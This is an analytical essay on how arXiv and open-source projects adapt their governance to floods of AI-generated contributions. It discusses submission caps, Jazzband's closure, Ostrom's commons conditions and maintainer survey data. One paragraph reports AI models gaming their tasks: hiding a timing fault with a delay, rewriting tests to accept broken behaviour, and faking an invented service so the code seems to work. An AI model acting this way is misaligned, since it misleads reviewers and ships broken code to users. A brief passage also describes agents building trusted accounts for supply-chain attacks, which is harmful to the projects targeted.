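Submissions rose by 4.4% to a record 42,152 in the first month of the cap (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026). If 1,000 people had each been sending ten papers a month, a limit of two would have removed 8,000 submissions. Either there were far fewer such people, or their co-authors submitted for them, or growth among everyone else made up the difference. One month of data is too little to tell which, and October might have had even more submissions without the cap. The cap was meant to share moderators' time more fairly, so waiting times for people who submit one paper a month would be a better test of its success than total submissions.

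### What a program can't check in a text

arXiv's recent measures closely resemble those of software projects. Endorsement works much like Vouch, and the cap on papers under consideration is nearly the same as GitHub's cap on open pull requests. All three text communities also make contributors answer for what they post, as many open-source AI policies do.

Software maintainers who fall out with whoever controls a project can fork it. Stack Overflow's licence also lets people copy its answers, but the moderators couldn't take the site's readers with them, so they went on strike instead.

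ArXiv also has a stronger reason than Wikipedia to screen submitters and papers in advance, because its mistakes are harder to undo. A Wikipedia editor can revert a bad edit in seconds, but a preprint joins the permanent scholarly record once arXiv announces it. Moderators can later withdraw it or attach a warning, though by then other researchers may have cited it.

The biggest difference is that a software project can run automatic tests on every contribution. The closest equivalent for an article or preprint is a program that checks whether each reference exists. It would catch the 7% of flagged articles in Wiki Education's check that had invented sources, but would miss most of those whose sources were real but didn't support the text. A language model could compare each claim with its source, but it would need access to the source, and someone would have to check its results. Code in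 a Stack Overflow answer can in principle be run, though it is often a fragment that works only inside the questioner's program.

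## Is the past a good guide to how governance will adapt?

Open-source projects have dealt with floods of poor contributions before, which gives some people confidence that they will deal with AI-generated ones. GitHub's Ashley Wolf places Vouch in a tradition that includes Advogato, the credit system of the website software Drupal and the sign-off lines in Linux. Wolf expects open source to develop new norms and tools, as the early internet did. Written out, the argument goes:

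1. Communities responded to earlier shocks with new rules.
2. Those rules worked well enough.
3. AI-generated contributions are a shock of the same kind.
4. Governance will therefore probably adapt again.

### Communities did write new rules

The first premise has plenty of support. Slashdot rationed moderators' power when its editors fell behind, Debian introduced a formal application process, Linux adopted the DCO after the SCO lawsuit, and Hacktoberfest changed its rules two days after the spam began. Projects are now writing rules about AI too, and had already revised about half of the policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked.

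Most projects still have no such rules, however. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, screened GitHub's 800 most-starred repositories, leaving out those that weren't software, and found explicit rules on AI contributions in only 37. They added 30 more cases by following links from those projects, and sorted all 67 by general approach. Some prohibited AI-generated work, others allowed it if contributors disclosed it or took responsibility for it, and a third group applied its existing quality standards.

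With this last approach, a project may have adapted perfectly well without an AI policy. If a maintainer already refuses patches that are untested or too large to review, she may not need a separate rule for patches written by a model. The first premise is therefore fairly safe, but it establishes little, because a community in trouble can write rules that don't help.

### The projects that didn't last

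Earlier rules protected the quality of accepted work more reliably than they protected newcomers. Hacktoberfest kept most of its participants when it made its rule stricter, and curl kept its good reporters without paying them. But Wikipedia lost many well-meaning newcomers as it tightened its controls, and ESLint had to close its contributor pool.

Even this mixed record may overstate how well communities adapt, because researchers mostly study the ones that survived. Suppose 100 projects face a flood of bad contributions and 60 survive, 48 of which had adopted stricter rules. Someone who looks only at the survivors will find that 80% had tightened their rules and may conclude that this saved them. But if 32 of the 40 failed projects had also tightened their rules, the share is the same 80%, and the rules made no visible difference.

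Recent research has this bias too. The repositories that Yang and colleagues sampled had a median age of ten years and a median of more than 1,000 contributors. Afroz and colleagues required projects to have stayed active through 2025, and excluded any that had been archived or had turned off issues or pull requests. These criteria were reasonable because the study needed continuous data, but they removed the projects that had coped worst.

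Usenet is a discouraging precedent. Its users had both moderated groups and programs that cancelled spam, but over the following decade most discussion still moved to the web. People left partly because of spam, but also because web forums were easier to use.

A more recent casualty is Jazzband, a collective that maintained Python packages. Every member could change its projects' code directly, so individual maintainers didn't have to do all the work alone. Over ten years it grew to 3,135 members and 84 projects. On 14 March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, stopped accepting new members and announced that Jazzband would close.

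Leidel's announcement, Jazzband's *We are all part of this* (2026), begins with the "slopocalypse", his name for the flood of AI-generated spam on GitHub. He had designed Jazzband for a world where the worst likely accident was someone merging the wrong pull request. With so much spam, he no longer thought it safe to let every new member merge pull requests.

But he writes that "the cracks have been showing for much longer". Every project transfer and every change to publishing permissions went through him. As early as 2017, people had asked whether Jazzband was sustainable. In 2021 he presented a plan to add managers, write clearer guidelines and raise money, but almost none of it happened. Volunteers who offered to help tended to step back after a while, and he blames his own failure to give them a structure. The podcast Talk Python likewise describes AI as the "accelerant" of Jazzband's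 end.

Jazzband therefore counts against the second premise, because it had known about its main weakness for nine years without fixing it. AI-generated contributions made the delay more dangerous, but AI alone does not explain most of what happened.

Jazzband's end was also less final than a company's failure would be, because open-source code outlives the group that looks after it. Several of Jazzband's projects have moved to Django Commons, a newer collective with five administrators instead of one. This is adaptation of a sort, since a better-organised group replaced a weaker one, but it leaves gaps. When Leidel wrote, he knew of no similar home for projects outside the Django web framework, including pip-tools, which has 23 million downloads a month.

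Other withdrawals are harder to trace. Afroz and colleagues quote a discussion among open-source mentors in which one person mentioned that several Python groups were "taking the year off due to burnout". Nobody keeps a complete list of such cases, so we can't calculate what share of projects adapted successfully. Ostrom's work on shared resources is stronger on this point, because she examined arrangements that had failed as well as those that had lasted.

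### How AI differs from earlier shocks

The third premise is the weakest. Like earlier floods of contributions, AI-generated ones are easy to send and take time to judge, but they differ in at least five ways.

Debian could stop accepting maintainers for months while it designed a new process, but curl has had to change its approach repeatedly in one year because the reports it receives have gone from mostly invented to mostly accurate. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg calls the decision to take security reports on GitHub "a mistake". The project reversed it after a month, which shows that a small team can correct itself quickly. Mistakes that drive away newcomers take longer to notice, and by then the tools may have changed again.

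Developers merged nearly twice as many pull requests as a year earlier, according to GitHub's May 2026 post *Welcome to Maintainer Month*. AI also creates a newer problem, duplicate reports, because many people run the same model on the same code. Baltes and colleagues report that duplicates filled the Linux kernel's security mailing list and made it, in Linus Torvalds's words, "almost entirely unmanageable". The kernel's developers responded by moving AI-found bugs off the private list. Software can help with duplicates by grouping similar reports for a person to check.

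Maintainers could recognise most Hacktoberfest spam at a glance, but AI-generated code can look competent and still be wrong in ways that take expertise to see. Baltes and colleagues describe models that add a delay to hide a timing fault, or rewrite a test so that it accepts the broken behaviour. One developer saw a model invent an outside service and then write a fake version of it, so that everything appeared to work. Projects can check for some of these problems automatically. For example, if a patch is meant to fix a bug, a project can run the patch's new test on the old code, where it should fail.

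**Accounts with a history.** Jia Tan's operators spent more than two years building one trusted identity. An agent could make small, useful contributions through many accounts at once, and each account would grow older and collect merged pull requests without a person managing it. A Reddit user quoted by Afroz and colleagues believes that people are already building realistic profiles for such attacks. Meeting contributors in person, as Debian's developers do, would still expose most of these accounts, but it would be practical for few projects.

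Wiles, who sits on the steering council of the Django web framework, writes that contributors used to carve their pull requests "out of granite with a chisel". That effort kept out people who didn't care much. Earlier communities could replace a lost barrier with another one, such as a waiting period or a written explanation. A barrier like this works only if it is harder for a careless contributor to get past than for a serious one. If explaining a design takes 20 minutes for someone who understands it and three hours for someone who doesn't, requiring an explanation separates the two well. It stops working if an agent can write a convincing explanation for either person in two minutes.

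This loss of effort as a signal is the best reason to doubt the precedents, because it weakens the remedies that depend on effort. Automated tests and caps on the number of submissions never depended on it, so the loss doesn't weaken them.

### What maintainers gain

Maintainers can use the same AI tools as contributors. Usenet's regulars had no way to teach ten times as many newcomers, but maintainers today can have a model summarise a patch, look for faults, write a missing test or group duplicate reports. They can also take a good idea from a poor pull request and have their own agent write the fix. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026), Zorz reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

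How much this helps depends on whether a person still has to look at every contribution. If so,

total review time = number of contributions × time per contribution.

Suppose AI cuts the time maintainers spend on each contribution by 40%. Their total workload stays below its old level until contributions have risen by two-thirds. If contributions double, the workload is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times what it was.

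Baltes and colleagues make the same point without giving numbers. They would let a tool act alone, for instance to close duplicate reports, only after a project had measured its error rate. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how many decisions maintainers will eventually delegate in this way. That number could change quickly as models improve, and no earlier shock is a guide to it.

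### The pasture and its rules

Baltes and colleagues base their view of AI slop as a tragedy of the commons on 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts, which they studied in their earlier paper, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026). They selected discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts are good for understanding the complaints but not for measuring how common the problem is.

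In Hardin's example, herders ruined their shared pasture because nothing restrained them. Ostrom found that communities that managed a shared resource for a long time tended to meet eight conditions. Baltes and colleagues turn these conditions into proposals for software projects. The table compares Ostrom's conditions with the present state of open source.

| Ostrom's condition | Does it hold in open source? |
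|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly. Projects can restrict strangers, but anyone can open a new account. |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes. Each project writes its own. |
| Users can help to change the rules | Partly. Established members can, but newcomers rarely have a say. |
| Monitoring of what users do | Good for tests and other evidence, poor for AI use. |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Partly. Projects can limit or ban people, but a banned person can return under another name. |
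| Quick, inexpensive ways to settle disputes | Rarely. Few projects offer an appeal against a rejection. |
| Outside authorities respect the community's rules | Mostly, but projects depend on GitHub for the means to enforce them. |
| Larger bodies handle problems that no single group can | Weakly. Foundations exist, but many have little money. |

The conditions about people hold least well in open source. Fishers who share a bay usually know one another, can see who has put out too many nets, and expect to meet again next season. A maintainer may never hear from a contributor again and can't see how the code was written. In the forum discussion *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a member of Python's core team wrote that the only sure way to keep AI out would be to close public pull requests and check the core developers' own tools, which the writer called "unreasonable".

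For this reason, Baltes and colleagues would monitor the contribution instead of the contributor. Each project would list the evidence a reviewer needs, such as a test for every bug fix, and would ask for more when the change is risky or reviewers are short of time. The same requirements would apply whether or not the contributor had used AI. A contributor who left something out would first get the work back to complete, and only repeated violations would bring a limit or a loss of rights. This adapts Ostrom sensibly, but it considerably changes her first condition, which concerned who could use the resource.

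A good policy file is not enough to settle disputes or solve shared problems. At Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, a member of the technical steering committee submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code. Yang and colleagues report that more than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. Established developers can organise a petition, but a rejected newcomer usually just leaves. Larger bodies differ widely in income. According to Zorz, the Apache Software Foundation had an income of about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's $292 million.

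The comparison with a pasture also overstates the risk that reviewers' time will run out. A maintainer can turn off pull requests in a minute, whereas Hardin's herders could not keep one another's cows out. Projects are more likely to close themselves to outside contributors and then find that they have nobody to succeed the current maintainers.

### Will maintainers still have a reason to stay?

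Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, describe a danger that contribution rules can't address. In vibe coding, a person tells an AI agent what to build, and the agent chooses and combines open-source packages. The person may never learn which packages it used. Maintainers then lose the visitors who used to read the documentation, report bugs, hire them or buy related products.

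In the economists' model, a developer first pays to create a program without knowing how good it will be. Once she knows, she decides whether to publish it, which takes further work. She publishes if she expects enough users, because each one who deals with the project directly brings her some reward. Let *v* be the share of use that goes through AI agents. Two things happen as *v* rises:

- The developer's reward per user falls to (1 − *v*) of its old level.
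- Software becomes cheaper to build, because agents make existing packages easier to use.

Koren and colleagues take *v* = 0.7 as an example. With their preferred values for the rest of the model, the cost of building software falls by about 12%, while the reward falls by 70%. Developers would start as many projects as before only if the reward fell by no more than 11%. Putting the same values into the paper's formulas gives 74% fewer new projects, 70% fewer published packages and a drop of about 36% in users' total gain from them.

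In the early stages, when developers use AI but users still visit projects themselves, the model predicts about 16% more new projects and no fall in the number published. Good results in the first years of AI coding therefore don't rule out a later decline.

Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, provides some evidence of the lost visitors. Its creator said in January 2026 that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using the tool. This is only one company, and its revenue depended heavily on visitors.

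The size of the predicted collapse depends on the assumption that every reward comes from direct users. If agents' users bring nothing, then in the model, 84% of the reward has to come from elsewhere. Koren and colleagues consider grants and contracts as sources, but doubt that these could cover so much. But contributors in the survey by Gerosa and colleagues named learning and fun far more often than pay. Those rewards don't depend on how many people read the documentation, though checking strangers' AI-generated patches may provide little of either.

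Some of the numbers are also guesses by analogy. Nobody has measured how readily users switch between open-source packages, so the paper uses an estimate from video games. Each package in the model has a single developer, with no reviewers or queue of pull requests. The paper is best read as a warning that a project could filter contributions perfectly and still lose its maintainers because the work no longer rewards them.

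Koren and colleagues describe their paper as "a call to action" and suggest that AI companies share subscription income with the people who write the packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. A single project can't arrange this, so the plan would need the kind of larger body that Ostrom's last condition requires.

### Are cheap defences a trap?

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how their projects were responding to AI-generated contributions, and listed 11 measures. They then asked open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one, and received 229 valid responses.

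| Measure | Effort required | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated checks | Low | 73% |
| Close pull requests with obvious warning signs, without review | Low | 71% |
| Verify that contributors understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for the contributor's plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
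| Flag risky submissions by size, account age and similar signs | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Rely on verified identity or endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share sorting and review among more people | High | 34% |

Average support falls with effort, from 69% for low-effort measures to 41% for high-effort ones. Afroz and colleagues fear a "rigidity trap", in which projects choose low-effort defences that save time now but keep out newcomers, and the damage appears only when too few people are left to replace the maintainers.

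The survey supports only the first part of this. Respondents reported what they intended to do, and they may not do it. The low-effort measures also differ in how much they exclude. Better automated checks can help strangers by showing them what to fix before a maintainer judges their work. Closing pull requests unread is riskier, though one interviewee who favoured automatic rejection was talking about huge rewrites that nobody had approved. Two-thirds of respondents said they were likely to check contributors' understanding, which takes more work and can help newcomers learn.

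Whether a trap closes depends on how a restriction affects departures as well as arrivals. Take a project with ten maintainers that loses a fifth of them each year and recruits two:

- If a restriction halves recruitment and changes nothing else, the project has nine maintainers after one year and about seven after four. In the long run it has five.
- If the restriction also makes the work bearable, so that only a tenth leave each year, one recruit a year is enough to keep ten.

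In the first case, the trap exists and gets worse, because a smaller team has more reason to restrict contributions further. In the second, the restriction may have saved the project, although fewer newcomers get in. Nobody has measured both effects for the same projects, and a year of data would barely show the difference between nine maintainers and ten.

Other observers think projects are adapting well. Hora and colleagues point out that contribution guidelines and codes of conduct also began as scattered experiments before they settled into familiar forms. They expect AI policies to follow the same path. Most of the policies they found permit AI with conditions. Wiles describes how Django automatically closes pull requests that break its guidelines, but explains exactly what is wrong and how to fix it. He says this is "working surprisingly well" but gives no figures. Even so, the approach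 weakens the claim that low-effort defences have to shut people out.

Stenberg doesn't believe AI will kill open source either. He also wrote in October that curl's main maintainers felt "brought to the brink", and that its latest rule change might not be the last. He admits he is bad at predicting the future and prefers to look a few months ahead and adjust quickly. Curl can work like this partly because a company pays him to maintain it full-time. Leidel had a plan for Jazzband too, but he was a volunteer with other duties and had to find time to change its rules in the same hours he used to keep it running.
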